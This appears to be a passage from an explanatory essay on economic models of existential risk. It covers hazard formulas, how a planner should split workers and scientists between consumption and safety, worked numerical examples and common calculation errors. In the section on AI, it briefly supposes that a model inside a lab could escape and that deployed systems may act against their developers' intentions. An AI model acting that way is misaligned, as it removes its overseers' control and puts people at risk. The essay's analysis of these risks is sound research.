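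Adding $x^{b}$ gives safety workers a role in the model, but it may exaggerate how many experiments they can cover at once. Suppose $b$ is about 1, $\zeta$ is 1 and society plans two dangerous experiments. To halve the risk of each, society must halve consumption in both periods if it runs them one after the other, but in only one period if it runs them together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is realistic for monitoring wastewater, which can reveal a new pathogen whichever laboratory it came from. It is unrealistic for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. AI safety includes both kinds of work. A better method for understanding what happens inside models can help every developer, but somebody has to test each new model separately.

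Whether risk comes from states or transitions matters most for proposals to halt growth. Halting is perfectly safe if all risk comes from transitions, but not if any comes from states, because that hazard never falls once growth stops. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that when there is state risk, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

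A simpler approach is to treat AI as one dangerous event. In his paper on AI spending, Jones considers a risk that people face over a decade or two. A simple formula for such a risk is

$$p(s)=p_0\left(1-r+r\,e^{-\kappa s}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the chance of catastrophe with no safety work, $s$ is safety effort as a share of output, $r$ is the fraction of the risk that effort can remove, and $\kappa$ measures how quickly it does so. Suppose $p_0$ is 1 percent, half of the risk is removable, and each 1 percent of output halves the removable part that remains. Spending 1 percent lowers the risk to 0.75 percent, spending 2 percent lowers it to about 0.63 percent, and no amount of spending gets it below 0.5 percent. Spread over 20 years, the original risk is a hazard of about 0.05 percent a year. After that the danger is over, and so are the safety workers' jobs.

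### What lasts, and what happens with no safety work

| Formula | What an extra safety worker changes | Flow of effort or stock of knowledge | Hazard if nobody works on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, safety goods per person | Each person's supply of safety goods | Both: workers' effort is a flow, designs are a stock | Infinite |
| Aschenbrenner, economy-wide totals | The world's supply of safety goods | Both, as in Jones | Infinite, if anyone consumes anything |
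| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state risk | The share of potential output consumed | Flow | $\bar\delta A^{a}$ |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, transition risk | The share consumed while new technology arrives | Flow | $\bar\delta A^{a}\dot A^{\zeta}$, or zero if technology stands still |
| One-off AI risk | The chance of a single event | Total effort, with no distinction | $p_0$ over the whole period |

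In the two-sector models, safety designs carry over from one year to the next. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society chooses $x$ afresh at each moment, and this year's safety work does not lower next year's risk.

The infinite hazards in the table are hard to take literally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the historian Thomas Moynihan, who argues that the idea of a human-made existential catastrophe essentially did not exist 300 years ago. So apparently nobody was working to prevent one, yet humanity survived. Dividing by $H$ is a convenient way to get diminishing returns, but it makes the hazard unrealistically high when $H$ is close to zero.

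The state-risk formula avoids this problem. With the numbers in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation ($\bar\delta$ at 0.00012 and $A$ at about 9 today), the hazard with no safety work is about 0.1 percent a year. But the first safety worker has only a limited effect, so a planner may hire none even as the hazard climbs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this may be unappealing and offer a variant where the hazard is finite without safety work but the first effort lowers it extremely steeply, so a planner who puts any value on the future always does some safety work.

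### Evidence on the responses of risk

Nobody can estimate $\epsilon$ or $\beta$ from data, because there are no observations of how often civilisation ends at different levels of consumption and safety work. There are two indirect arguments about their values, but neither is very strong.

Aschenbrenner argues from history that $\epsilon$ exceeds $\beta$. Over the past century, world output grew many times over, and human-made risk apparently grew too, since nuclear winter and engineered pandemics weren't possible in 1920. If the share of output spent on safety didn't fall over that time, the hazard in his formula can rise only if $\epsilon$ is larger than $\beta$. He could not find good data on safety spending, but it seems to have started from almost nothing, so its share of output has probably risen.

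This is plausible, but it gives only the sign of the scale effect. It also fits awkwardly with his illustrative values, $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.3$. Suppose consumption grew 20-fold over the century and safety goods grew 1,000-fold, which is easy when they start near zero. With those values, the hazard would have fallen by nearly 60 percent. It would have risen only if $\epsilon$ were more than 2.3 times $\beta$. Alternatively, the constant $\bar\delta$ may have jumped when physicists learned to split the atom. In that case the trend reflects particular inventions and is weak evidence about the effect of consumption.

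The other argument starts from an estimate by the researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley. They judge that spending \$400 billion effectively over a decade would lower the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent by at least 0.1 percentage points. The 1.85 percent is based on educated guesses by the philosopher Toby Ord. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use only the proportional change, a reduction of at least 5.4 percent. They put the present value of world consumption over the decade at about \$626 trillion, so the cost is 0.064 percent of it. For giving up 0.064 percent of consumption to reduce risk by at least 5.4 percent, $b$ has to be at least 87.

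That number is unsuitable for large changes. With $b$ at 87, giving up 1 percent of consumption would remove 58 percent of the hazard, and giving up 10 percent would remove more than 99.9 percent. More likely, a few cheap and effective projects remain unfunded, and returns drop sharply once those are funded. The estimate still supports the assumption that $b$ is currently above 1, since this would hold even if Shulman and Thornley had overstated the benefit 80-fold.

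The figure of 87 is also not an estimate of $\beta$, because $b$ measures how risk responds to the share of output consumed, while $\beta$ measures how it responds to the quantity of safety goods. Converting between them requires knowing how much the world already spends on safety. Ord put spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about \$100 million a year in 2020. An extra \$40 billion a year would be a 400-fold increase from that base, so a 5.4 percent reduction in risk implies a $\beta$ of only about 0.01. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure probably greatly underestimates safety effort in their sense, because it leaves out consumption lost to regulation and safety work that people do mainly for other reasons. If the true base is \$40 billion, the same reduction implies a $\beta$ of 0.08. These values are well below 0.3, though they are minimums because Shulman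 and Thornley describe the reduction as "at least" this large.

The evidence for AI in particular is no better. The central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) is the productivity of safety research, which Gan says nobody has measured in units of hazard.

### Which formula suits AI

Total consumption is a poor proxy for danger from AI, because a model running inside a laboratory may have no customers and still be capable of escaping. The hazard should instead depend on how capable AI systems are. It should probably include both state risk and transition risk, as it does in Gan's model. State risk arises because a deployed system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it stays in use. Transition risk arises because training a stronger system creates one whose properties nobody knows yet, and it is the only one of the two that a pause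 in development removes.

On the safety side, the two-sector models have something that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's lacks, which is research that stays useful. Methods for testing or aligning one model often carry over to the next, though perhaps not completely. Putting these pieces together gives a hazard of the form

$$\delta=\bigl(\text{state risk}(A)+\text{risk per step}(A)\times\dot A\bigr)\,f(H),\qquad H=B^{\alpha}L_h,$$

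where $A$ is now the capability of AI systems and $f$ falls from 1 towards zero as safety goods increase. With no safety work, $f$ is 1 and the danger is finite. Gan builds a model along these lines, with computing power in place of workers.

This form has more unknowns than anyone can fill in, so a simpler one is often better. Aschenbrenner's formula is the most convenient for dividing labour because workers and scientists appear in it separately. It can be used for moderate changes from an existing split if $\beta$ matches what safety work achieves near that split, but not to predict what would happen with no safety workers. The one-off formula suits a decision about the next decade or two. It assumes that the danger ends when the transition does, so it undervalues safety research that remains useful afterwards if powerful AI systems are still hard to control.

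## Solving for the planner's split at one date

Suppose the planner divides today's workers between consumption and safety, using only the designs that already exist. The planner should keep moving workers into safety as long as the next one would do more good there than in consumption. Each move does less good than the one before, partly because safety work has diminishing returns and partly because there is less danger left to remove. The split is best when one more worker would do as much good in safety as in consumption.

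### Moving one worker

Take Aschenbrenner's hazard formula, $\delta=\bar\delta\,C^{\epsilon}H^{-\beta}$, and move a small fraction $\Delta$ of all workers from consumption to safety. Consumption workers make up a share $l$ of the total, so their number falls by the proportion $\Delta/l$, and consumption falls by the same proportion. Each person loses $c\,\Delta/l$ of consumption per year. A unit of consumption is worth $u'(c)$ in utility, so the cost per person is

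$$u'(c)\,c\,\frac{\Delta}{l}.$$

Safety goods rise by the proportion $\Delta/(1-l)$, which lowers the hazard by $\beta$ times that proportion. The hazard also falls because people are consuming less, by $\epsilon$ times $\Delta/l$. The total fall is

$$\delta\left(\frac{\beta}{1-l}+\frac{\epsilon}{l}\right)\Delta.$$

Let $v$ be the utility that a person can expect from the whole future, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Lowering this year's chance of catastrophe by one in a million is then worth a millionth of $v$. Setting the cost equal to the gain and cancelling $\Delta$ gives

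$$\frac{u'(c)\,c}{l}=v\,\delta\left(\frac{\beta}{1-l}+\frac{\epsilon}{l}\right).$$

Both sides are amounts per person. The planner adds up everybody's losses and everybody's gains, so the size of the population cancels. (It wouldn't cancel for a company that paid the whole cost and received a small part of the benefit.)

Now divide both sides by $u'(c)\,c$ and define $V=v/(u'(c)\,c)$. This is the discounted value of survival, measured in years of current consumption. Multiplying by $l$ and rearranging gives the rule for workers:

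$$\frac{1-l}{l}=\frac{\beta\,\delta V}{1-\epsilon\,\delta V}.$$

The left side is the number of safety workers per consumption worker. On the right, $\delta V$ is the expected loss from one year's danger. If $\delta V$ is 0.19, a year of this danger is as bad as losing 19 percent of that year's consumption. One percent more safety goods would remove $\beta$ percent of this loss, so the numerator measures what safety goods are worth.

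The denominator measures the value of extra consumption minus the harm from the danger it adds. One percent more consumption gives people a benefit worth 1 percent of a year's consumption, but it also raises the hazard $\delta$ by $\epsilon$ percent, a loss worth $\epsilon\,\delta V$ percent of a year's consumption. If $\epsilon\,\delta V$ is above 1, the extra consumption does more harm than good, and the split can't be the best one because the planner could improve it by cutting consumption, even if the safety sector had no use for the workers. The cut lowers $\delta$, and it also lowers $V$, since survival is worth fewer years of consumption to poorer people. The planner keeps cutting until $\epsilon\,\delta V$ is below 1.

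In Jones's *Life and Growth*, consumption is harmless, so $\epsilon$ is zero, the rule simplifies to $(1-l)/l=\beta\,\delta V$, and $\delta V$ has no upper limit.

### What survival is worth

The value of survival, $v$, is the expected utility that the planner maximises, counted from date $t$ and given survival until then:

$$v_t=\int_t^\infty e^{-\rho(\tau-t)}\,\frac{M_\tau}{M_t}\,u(c_\tau)\,d\tau.$$

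There is an easier way to calculate it, which investors also use to price a share that pays dividends. Over the next short interval $dt$, a person enjoys utility $u(c)\,dt$. At the end of the interval the person still has the rest of the future, which is now worth $v+\dot v\,dt$. That has to be marked down by $\rho\,dt$ for impatience and by $\delta\,dt$ for the chance that a catastrophe came first:

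$$v=u(c)\,dt+(1-\rho\,dt-\delta\,dt)(v+\dot v\,dt).$$

Multiply this out, drop the terms in $dt^2$, and write $g_v=\dot v/v$ for the growth rate of $v$. The result is

$$v=\frac{u(c)}{\rho+\delta-g_v},\qquad V=\frac{u(c)/(u'(c)\,c)}{\rho+\delta-g_v}.$$

The numerator of $V$ is the relative value of a life-year, which is about 4 today. The hazard appears next to the discount rate because both reduce the value of future years, the hazard because those years may never come and the discount rate because people care less about them.

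Equation 32 in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft has a misprint. Its denominator is $\rho-\delta+g_v$, which reverses the signs of the hazard and the growth term. Equation 29 of the same draft leads to the form above, which Jones also gives. The signs matter a lot at high hazards. With a ratio of 4, $\rho$ at 2 percent, $\delta$ at 1 percent and no growth in $v$, the correct $V$ is 133. The misprinted formula gives 400, because it wrongly makes the value of the future rise with the hazard.

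It is also easy to use the wrong growth rate, because $g_v$ is growth in utility, not dollars. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1.5, consumption grows at 2 percent a year forever and the hazard stays at 0.1 percent. Then $v$ grows at 0.3 percent a year and $V$ is 221. The dollar value of survival grows at 3.3 percent, mostly because an extra dollar adds less utility when people are richer. Putting 3.3 percent into the formula would make the denominator negative. A calculation in dollars works if it also replaces $\rho$ with the interest rate, $\rho+\gamma g$, which is 5 percent here. The denominator is then 1.8 percent, the same as in the utility calculation.

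### A worked example

Take a ratio of 4, $\rho$ at 2 percent, $\beta$ at 0.3, $\epsilon$ at 0.4, and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. To keep things simple, assume that the value of life isn't growing. Then

$$V=\frac{4}{0.02+0.001}\approx190,\qquad \delta V\approx0.19,$$

$$\frac{1-l}{l}=\frac{0.3\times0.19}{1-0.4\times0.19}\approx0.062,$$

and the safety share is about 5.8 percent. With consumption growing at 2 percent as above, $V$ is 221 instead and the share is 6.8 percent.

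The rule can be checked by hand for a world with 1,000 workers, of whom 20 work on safety. Moving one more person into safety lowers consumption by 1/980, or 0.10 percent. Safety goods rise by 5 percent, which lowers the hazard by 1.5 percent, and the fall in consumption lowers it by another 0.04 percent. With $\delta V$ at 0.19, the lower hazard is worth 0.29 percent of a year's consumption, nearly three times the loss. If 58 people work on safety and the hazard is still 0.1 percent, the next one raises safety goods by only 1.7 percent. The gain and the loss are then both about 0.11 percent, so there is no reason to move anyone else.

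Aschenbrenner's simulation has nearly the same starting point. He looked for parameter values that would give a ratio of 4, a hazard of about 0.1 percent and about 95 percent of workers in consumption. Because he chose the 95 percent as a target, its close match with the figure here helps check the arithmetic but isn't evidence about how many safety workers the world needs.

The share depends heavily on the hazard. In the next table, only the hazard differs from the example, and the last column shows the share if consumption were harmless.

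| Hazard per year | $V$ | $\delta V$ | Safety share | Safety share if $\epsilon=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 199 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 190 | 0.19 | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 0.5% | 160 | 0.80 | 26% | 19% |
| 1% | 133 | 1.33 | 46% | 29% |
| 2% | 100 | 2.00 | 75% | 38% |
| 3% | 80 | 2.40 | 95% | 42% |

At a hazard of 0.1 percent, it hardly matters whether consumption is dangerous. At 1 percent, the danger from extra consumption cancels 53 percent of its benefit, and the planner moves far more people out of the consumption sector. At 3.3 percent, $\epsilon\,\delta V$ reaches 1.

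*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the draft, written with input from Trammell, questions an assumption behind the high shares in the lower rows. In the model, people can make consumption less dangerous only by consuming less. In practice they could also switch to safer ways of making the same goods, which would amount to lowering $\epsilon$. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.4 to 0.2 would reduce the share at a hazard of 1 percent from 46 percent to 35 percent.

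### Two effects of a higher hazard

A higher hazard makes safety work more useful, because removing 1 percent of a large danger saves more than removing 1 percent of a small one. It also makes the future less valuable, because people are less likely to live to see it. Without growth in $v$, both effects appear in

$$\delta V=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\rho+\delta}.$$

$\delta V$ always rises with the hazard, but by less and less. Doubling the hazard nearly doubles $\delta V$ when the hazard is far below the discount rate, but hardly changes it when the hazard is far above that rate. $\delta V$ can never exceed the relative value of a life-year.

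Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, which seems to contradict the table. The two are easier to reconcile if we distinguish safety work that lowers the hazard by a fixed amount from work that lowers it by a fixed percentage. A project that lowers the hazard by one in a million is worth $V$ millionths of a year's consumption, and $V$ falls from 190 to 133 when the hazard rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, so pessimism weakens the case for that project. In Aschenbrenner's formula, a given percentage increase in safety goods removes a fixed percentage of the hazard, so the same increase removes ten times as much when the hazard is ten times as high. For a planner who hardly discounts the future, the fall in $V$ nearly cancels this larger reduction, because $\delta/(\rho+\delta)$ is close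 to 1 at any substantial hazard.

The two effects also depend on the hazard in different years. Today's hazard determines how much a safety worker can achieve today, while later hazards determine how much of the future people can expect to enjoy. These hazards are equal only if the danger is permanent. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent for ten years and 0.1 percent afterwards, instead of 1 percent permanently. Then $V$ rises from 133 to 176, and today's safety share rises from 46 to 64 percent. In the formula, $v$ grows by 0.7 percent a year because the future becomes more valuable as the dangerous decade passes. A short period of danger therefore justifies more safety work while it lasts than a permanent danger of the same size.

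Impatience matters even more. If $\rho$ were 0.1 percent and the hazard were permanently 0.1 percent, $V$ would be 2,000 and the safety share would be 75 percent.

### Finding the hazard and the split together

The $\delta$ in the rule is the hazard that remains after the planner has chosen the split. Since the split changes the hazard, the planner has to find a split and a $\delta$ that are consistent with each other. This pair is called a fixed point.

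Suppose 2 percent of workers are in safety today and the hazard is 0.1 percent. Putting 0.1 percent into the rule gives a safety share of 5.8 percent. If the planner moves that many workers, the hazard becomes

$$0.1\%\times\left(\frac{0.942}{0.98}\right)^{0.4}\left(\frac{0.058}{0.02}\right)^{-0.3}\approx0.071\%.$$

With less danger left, a safety share of 5.8 percent is now too high. The rule gives 4.2 percent at the new hazard, which is slightly too low, because that share would leave the hazard at 0.079 percent. Repeating the calculation leads to a safety share of about 4.5 percent and a hazard of 0.077 percent. Strictly, the relative value of a life-year also falls, from 4 to about 3.9, because people are consuming 2.6 percent less, but the safety share still rounds to 4.5 percent.

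So 5.8 percent is the right share only if the hazard is 0.1 percent with 5.8 percent of workers already in safety. That world is more dangerous than the one in this calculation, because its hazard would be 0.14 percent if only 2 percent of its workers were in safety.

Only one such pair exists. As the safety share rises, each additional safety worker reduces a smaller hazard by a smaller percentage. The gain from moving workers into safety research therefore keeps falling relative to the loss from lower production, so the two can be equal at only one safety share.

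### When the best safety share is zero

The rule for workers is a special case of a simpler one. If giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard by $k$ percent, the sacrifice is worth making when $k\,\delta V$ is above 1. With Aschenbrenner's formula, $k$ is $\epsilon+\beta l/(1-l)$. This grows without limit as the safety share approaches zero, so the planner always employs some safety workers.

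In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state-risk formula, $\delta=\bar\delta A^a x^b$, $k$ equals $b$, which their simulation sets at 2. With the hazard at 0.1 percent and $V$ at 190, giving up 1 percent of consumption would then reduce risk by an amount worth only 0.38 percent of consumption, so the planner does no safety work.

With the same hazard, ratio and discount rate, one formula gives a safety share of 5.8 percent and the other gives zero, only because they make different assumptions about what the first few safety workers can achieve. If $b$ were 87, as the cost estimate by Shulman and Thornley implies, the planner would give up about 3 percent of consumption, and the hazard would fall from 0.1 percent to about 0.006 percent. The productivity of the first safety workers is therefore the most important thing to find out when few people work on safety.

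### Scientists

Since designs last, the planner has to look ahead when dividing scientists.

Let $p_A$ be the utility value of one more consumption design and $p_B$ that of one more safety design. Moving scientists into safety raises the number of safety designs found per year, $\dot B$, and lowers $\dot A$. Both respond to the number of scientists with the same exponent, $\lambda$, so it cancels when the planner sets the gain equal to the loss:

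$$\frac{1-s}{s}=\frac{p_B\,\dot B}{p_A\,\dot A}.$$

The planner should divide scientists in proportion to the value of what each group discovers.

One more safety design raises the output of safety goods by the proportion $\alpha/B$. That lowers the hazard by $\alpha\beta\delta/B$ this year, and it will lower it in every later year too. One more consumption design raises consumption by the proportion $\alpha/A$, with the same deduction for danger as in the rule for workers. Valuing all the later years in the same way as $v$ gives

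$$p_B=\frac{\alpha\beta\,\delta v/B}{r_B},\qquad p_A=\frac{\alpha\,(u'(c)\,c-\epsilon\,\delta v)/A}{r_A}.$$

Here $r_B$ is the discount rate $\rho$, minus the growth rate of $p_B$, minus $\phi$ times the growth rate of safety designs. The last term is there because today's designs affect how easily scientists find later ones. For consumption designs, $r_A$ has the same form. Putting these values into the rule gives

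$$\frac{1-s}{s}=\frac{1-l}{l}\cdot\frac{r_A}{r_B}\cdot\frac{g_B}{g_A},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the growth rates of the two stocks of designs. Scientists should follow the same split as workers, with two corrections. More of them should work on safety if safety designs keep their value better. Fewer should do so if research is adding to the stock of safety designs more slowly, in percentage terms, than to the stock of consumption designs.

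In the same example, the worker ratio is 0.062, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0. Suppose a consumption design loses 1.5 percent of its value each year because people are getting richer and designs are piling up, while a safety design keeps its value. Then $r_A$ is 3.5 percent and $r_B$ is 2 percent, which raises the ratio of safety scientists to consumption scientists by a factor of 1.75. Suppose also that consumption designs grow at 1 percent a year and safety designs at half a percent, which halves the ratio. The ratio is then $0.062\times1.75\times0.5$, or 0.054, so 5.1 percent of scientists should work on safety.

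These growth rates depend on where the scientists are, so this is another fixed point. Using the production formula for designs to remove $\dot A$ and $\dot B$ gives

$$\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1-\lambda}=\frac{p_B}{p_A}\left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{\phi}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the relative value of a safety design quadruples the number of safety scientists per consumption scientist. If $\lambda$ is 1, research has no diminishing returns at any one date, and the planner puts every scientist into whichever sector has the more valuable discoveries.

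Looking ahead matters most if the danger is temporary. Suppose the hazard of 0.1 percent disappears after 20 years. This changes little for workers, as $V$ rises to 197 and the safety share to 6.0 percent. But a safety design loses about two thirds of its value, because most of the years in which it would have protected people are now safe without it. A planner who expects AI risk to end soon should therefore favour people who guard and monitor current systems over research with long-term benefits.

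### How many scientists

The planner also has to choose the share of the population that does research, $\sigma$. Moving people from production to research, without changing the split within either group, gives

$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}=\frac{\lambda\,(p_A\dot A+p_B\dot B)}{u'(c)\,c+(\beta-\epsilon)\,\delta v}.$$

The numerator is the value of a year's discoveries, scaled down by $\lambda$ because extra scientists find less than those already at work. The denominator is the value of what workers make in a year. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\beta$, shrinking both sectors together makes the world slightly safer, so workers' output is worth a little less than the consumption it provides. In the example, the denominator is 98 percent of a year's consumption.

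With the numbers above, a year's discoveries are worth about 28 percent of a year's consumption, and only about a twentieth of that comes from safety designs. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the planner would have about 12 percent of the population work as scientists. In Jones's simulation, this share starts at around 10 percent and eventually reaches 28 percent. These figures are hard to compare with official statistics because, as Jones warns, the official definition of research is much narrower than an economist's.

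An allocation can satisfy the conditions above without being the best one, because they require only that small changes make no difference. The usual test for whether it is the best applies only to problems without increasing returns, and designs create increasing returns because any number of workers can use the same design. Jones relies instead on an argument by Paul Romer to show that a best allocation exists and satisfies these conditions. Only one path satisfies them in his model, so that path must be the best one.

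### Common errors

Most mistakes with these rules come from putting in a number that measures something slightly different:

- Using the hazard before mitigation. In the fixed-point example, this gives a safety share of 5.8 percent instead of 4.5 percent. The error is larger when the planner starts with very few safety workers, because the hazard then falls further as the planner adds more.
- Using a risk for a whole period as if it were a yearly hazard. A 1 percent risk spread over ten years is a hazard of 0.1 percent, for which the safety share is 5.8 percent. Entering 1 percent gives 46 percent. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists a confusion between cumulative risk and the risk in a single period among the errors that inflate the value of reducing existential risk.
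- Leaving the hazard out of the discount rate. Thorstad also lists ignoring background risk, meaning the other dangers that might end the future anyway. At a hazard of 1 percent, discounting at $\rho$ alone makes $V$ 200 instead of 133 and raises the safety share from 46 to 75 percent.
- Mixing per-person and total quantities. In per-person terms, Aschenbrenner's hazard is $\bar\delta\,N^{\epsilon-\beta}c^{\epsilon}h^{-\beta}$, where $N$ is the population. With 8 billion people and a scale effect of 0.1, the factor $N^{\epsilon-\beta}$ is about 10. Someone who leaves it out, but keeps a $\bar\delta$ meant for totals, gets a hazard ten times too low and a safety share of 0.6 percent.
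- Reading a share of output as a headcount. The two differ when some workers cost more than others. Jones's paper on AI spending states its results as shares of GDP, and AI safety researchers are expensive. If each one costs four times as much as an average worker produces, once computing power is included, then 5 percent of output pays for only 1.25 percent of workers.

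## How the best split changes as the economy grows

In the rule for workers, the best safety share depends on the product $\delta V$. The hazard rate $\delta$ measures how much danger is left to remove, and the discounted value of survival $V$ rises as people get richer if $\gamma$ is above 1. If the hazard falls as the economy grows, the planner moves people into safety only when $V$ rises faster than $\delta$ falls. If the hazard rises along with $V$, the planner has even more reason to move them.

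### Fewer lives to save, each worth more

In *Life and Growth*, consumption harms nobody, and 1 percent more safety goods per person lowers the death rate by $\beta$ percent. Suppose the safety share stays fixed and both sectors grow 1 percent a year. The death rate then falls by $\beta$ percent a year, while $V$ rises by about $\gamma-1$ percent a year once people are rich. The product rises only if

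$$\gamma>1+\beta.$$

Jones shows that when $\gamma$ is greater than $1+\beta$, the best shares of workers and scientists in consumption both shrink towards zero. When $\gamma$ is less than $1+\beta$, the shares in safety shrink towards zero instead, but the death rate keeps falling because better designs more than make up for the smaller share of workers. A constant split is best only when $\gamma$ equals $1+\beta$.

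The movement can be very slow. With $\beta$ at 0.3, $\gamma$ at 1.5 and the earlier growth example, in which consumption could grow 1 percent a year, the share of workers in consumption falls by 0.1 percent a year in the long run, so it takes about 700 years to halve. Consumption grows 0.8 percent a year rather than 1 percent, because scientists are leaving that sector too. $V$ rises 0.4 percent a year while the death rate falls 0.3 percent, and the difference of 0.1 percentage points drives the movement.

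In Jones's model, scientists keep moving into safety, which slows long-run consumption growth, whereas a one-time move would leave it unchanged. Across a range of plausible values, Jones finds that consumption grows at between 33 and 79 percent of its feasible rate, with an average of 56 percent. Growth in total output doesn't slow, because safety goods count as output too.

In Jones's simulation, designed to resemble the American economy, the life-saving sector has 36 percent of workers but only 21 percent of scientists today. The sector grows quickly at first because workers move into it, while its stock of designs grows more slowly than that of consumption designs. Consumption growth eventually falls to 1.3 percent a year, although 3.2 percent is feasible. But to match his targets, Jones needs a $\gamma$ of 2.7 and a $\beta$ of 0.6, both well above most of the estimates he cites.

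Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each generation decides whether to do research, gives a harsher result. Suppose success adds 2 percent to consumption and the chance of killing everyone alive is 0.1 percent. Research is then worthwhile until a year of life is worth about 20 times a year's consumption. If that ratio is 4 today and $\gamma$ is 1.5, it reaches 20 when people are about 13 times richer, and the best number of scientists then drops to zero. This is why the abstract of the published *Life and Growth* mentions growth "falling all the way to zero".

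### What health spending shows

People already buy safety for themselves, so Jones looks at health spending for signs that labour is moving in the predicted direction. These figures come from his April 2013 draft:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Health share of American research spending | about 7% (1960) | about 25% (2007) |
| Health share of research spending in eight rich countries | about 9% (1991) | 16% (2006) |
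| Medical equipment and drugs as a share of US patents | about 4% (1963) | more than 13% (1999) |

Health spending also rose as a share of GDP in all 16 rich countries that reported it in both 1971 and 2010.

To estimate $\beta$, Jones compares a 1.2 percent yearly fall in American death rates between 1960 and 2007 with a 4.1 percent yearly rise in real health spending. The ratio is 0.29, which is probably too high because it is based on the assumption that health spending caused the whole decline. Hall and Jones had estimated 0.10 to 0.25 for people aged 20 to 80. The threshold for $\gamma$ is therefore between 1.1 and 1.3, and the estimates of $\gamma$ from the value of life fall on both sides of it.

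The trends fit the case where labour moves into safety, but they don't establish it. Jones acknowledges that health spending may have risen for other reasons, and that research may have shifted towards health because spending did. He also cites a study by Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo in which hospital spending rose only 0.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, whereas spending on a luxury would be expected to rise by more than 1 percent. That study used temporary, local changes in income, and Jones doubts that it is much of a guide to decades of growth.

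The bigger difficulty is that a patient who pays for heart surgery gets the benefit, while most of the benefit of spending on existential safety goes to other people. Nobody has comparable figures for that kind of spending.

### When growth itself adds danger

In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, consumption raises the hazard, so growth can make the world more dangerous even while the safety sector grows. The outcome depends on the scale effect $\epsilon-\beta$ and on how much research grows with population. Write

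$$\theta=\frac{\alpha\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

for the long-run growth in output per person that comes with each 1 percent of population growth. Aschenbrenner cites a range of 0.5 to 2 from Jones and Romer.

| How risk responds to scale | Fixed safety share | Planner's path, $\gamma>1$ | Planner's path, $\gamma\le1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls: $\epsilon<\beta$ | Survival possible | Survival possible | Survival possible |
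| Rises moderately: $0<(\epsilon-\beta)/\beta<\theta$ | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible | Catastrophe certain |
| Rises too fast: $(\epsilon-\beta)/\beta>\theta$ | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

If risk falls with scale, the planner can improve on a fixed split by changing it over time, but the hazard falls to zero either way. Changing the split matters most when risk rises moderately with scale. In that case, the hazard grows without limit under a fixed split, but a planner with $\gamma$ above 1 moves people into safety research fast enough to bring it down.

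The condition for the last row comes from asking what happens if nearly everyone works on safety. With consumption per person constant, population growth at rate $n$ raises the hazard by $(\epsilon-\beta)n$ a year. Safety goods per person can grow at most $\theta n$ a year in the long run, which lowers the hazard by $\beta\theta n$. If

$$(\epsilon-\beta)n>\beta\theta n,$$

the hazard rises no matter how many people work on safety. Stopping population growth doesn't solve the problem, because safety research then slows to a halt with the hazard still high. Consumption could fall for ever instead, but people would eventually be so poor that they would rather be dead.

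Aschenbrenner's illustrative values, 0.4 for $\epsilon$ and 0.3 for $\beta$, give a ratio of one third, which is below the whole range for $\theta$. The margin isn't large, since with $\theta$ at 1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.4, survival requires a $\beta$ above 0.2. The estimates of $\beta$ derived earlier from Shulman and Thornley were only 0.01 and 0.08, though both are minimums. If $\beta$ were 0.08, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.16 for humanity to have any chance of survival in this model.

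Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible" and then sets it aside, since no intervention could change the outcome. Setting it aside makes sense for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives indefinitely. An impatient planner would still hire safety workers, because postponing a certain catastrophe by a century would greatly benefit the people living in that century.

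### Why the hazard eventually falls

As the safety share approaches 100 percent, the number of safety workers per consumption worker grows without limit. Under the rule for workers, this can happen only if $\epsilon\,\delta V$ approaches 1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.4, $\delta V$ settles at 2.5. Once $\delta V$ has settled, the hazard has to fall at the same rate as $V$ rises, and $V$ keeps rising only if $\gamma$ is above 1.

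With $\gamma$ at 1.5, population growth of 1 percent and $\theta$ at 1, consumption per person ends up growing 0.22 percent a year when 1 percent is feasible. The hazard falls 0.11 percent a year. If $\gamma$ is 0.75 instead, $V$ stops rising and the hazard settles at about 3 percent a year, which makes an early catastrophe very likely. (The draft's own formula gives 0.8 percent because it carries over the sign error in equation 32.)

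Aschenbrenner's simulation starts from today's hazard of about 0.1 percent, with about 95 percent of workers in consumption. The planner moves workers into safety first and moves scientists only later. This isn't enough to offset the growing economy at first, so the hazard rises for centuries before falling towards zero.

Aschenbrenner calls this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. The chance of surviving from today onwards is 19.3 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.65. This equals the risk from 1,650 years at today's hazard, so most of the danger lies far in the future.

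### Thirty years of faster growth

Aschenbrenner then raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent for 30 years, which leaves the population about 35 percent larger permanently. This raises the probability of long-run survival from 19.3 to 20.8 percent, a gain equivalent to avoiding 75 years at today's hazard. More people make more discoveries, so everyone gets richer sooner. Richer people put more weight on survival, so the planner moves labour into safety earlier and the hazard peaks earlier. For centuries, though, the hazard is higher than it would otherwise have been, and someone who measured it only during that time would wrongly conclude that faster growth had been a mistake.

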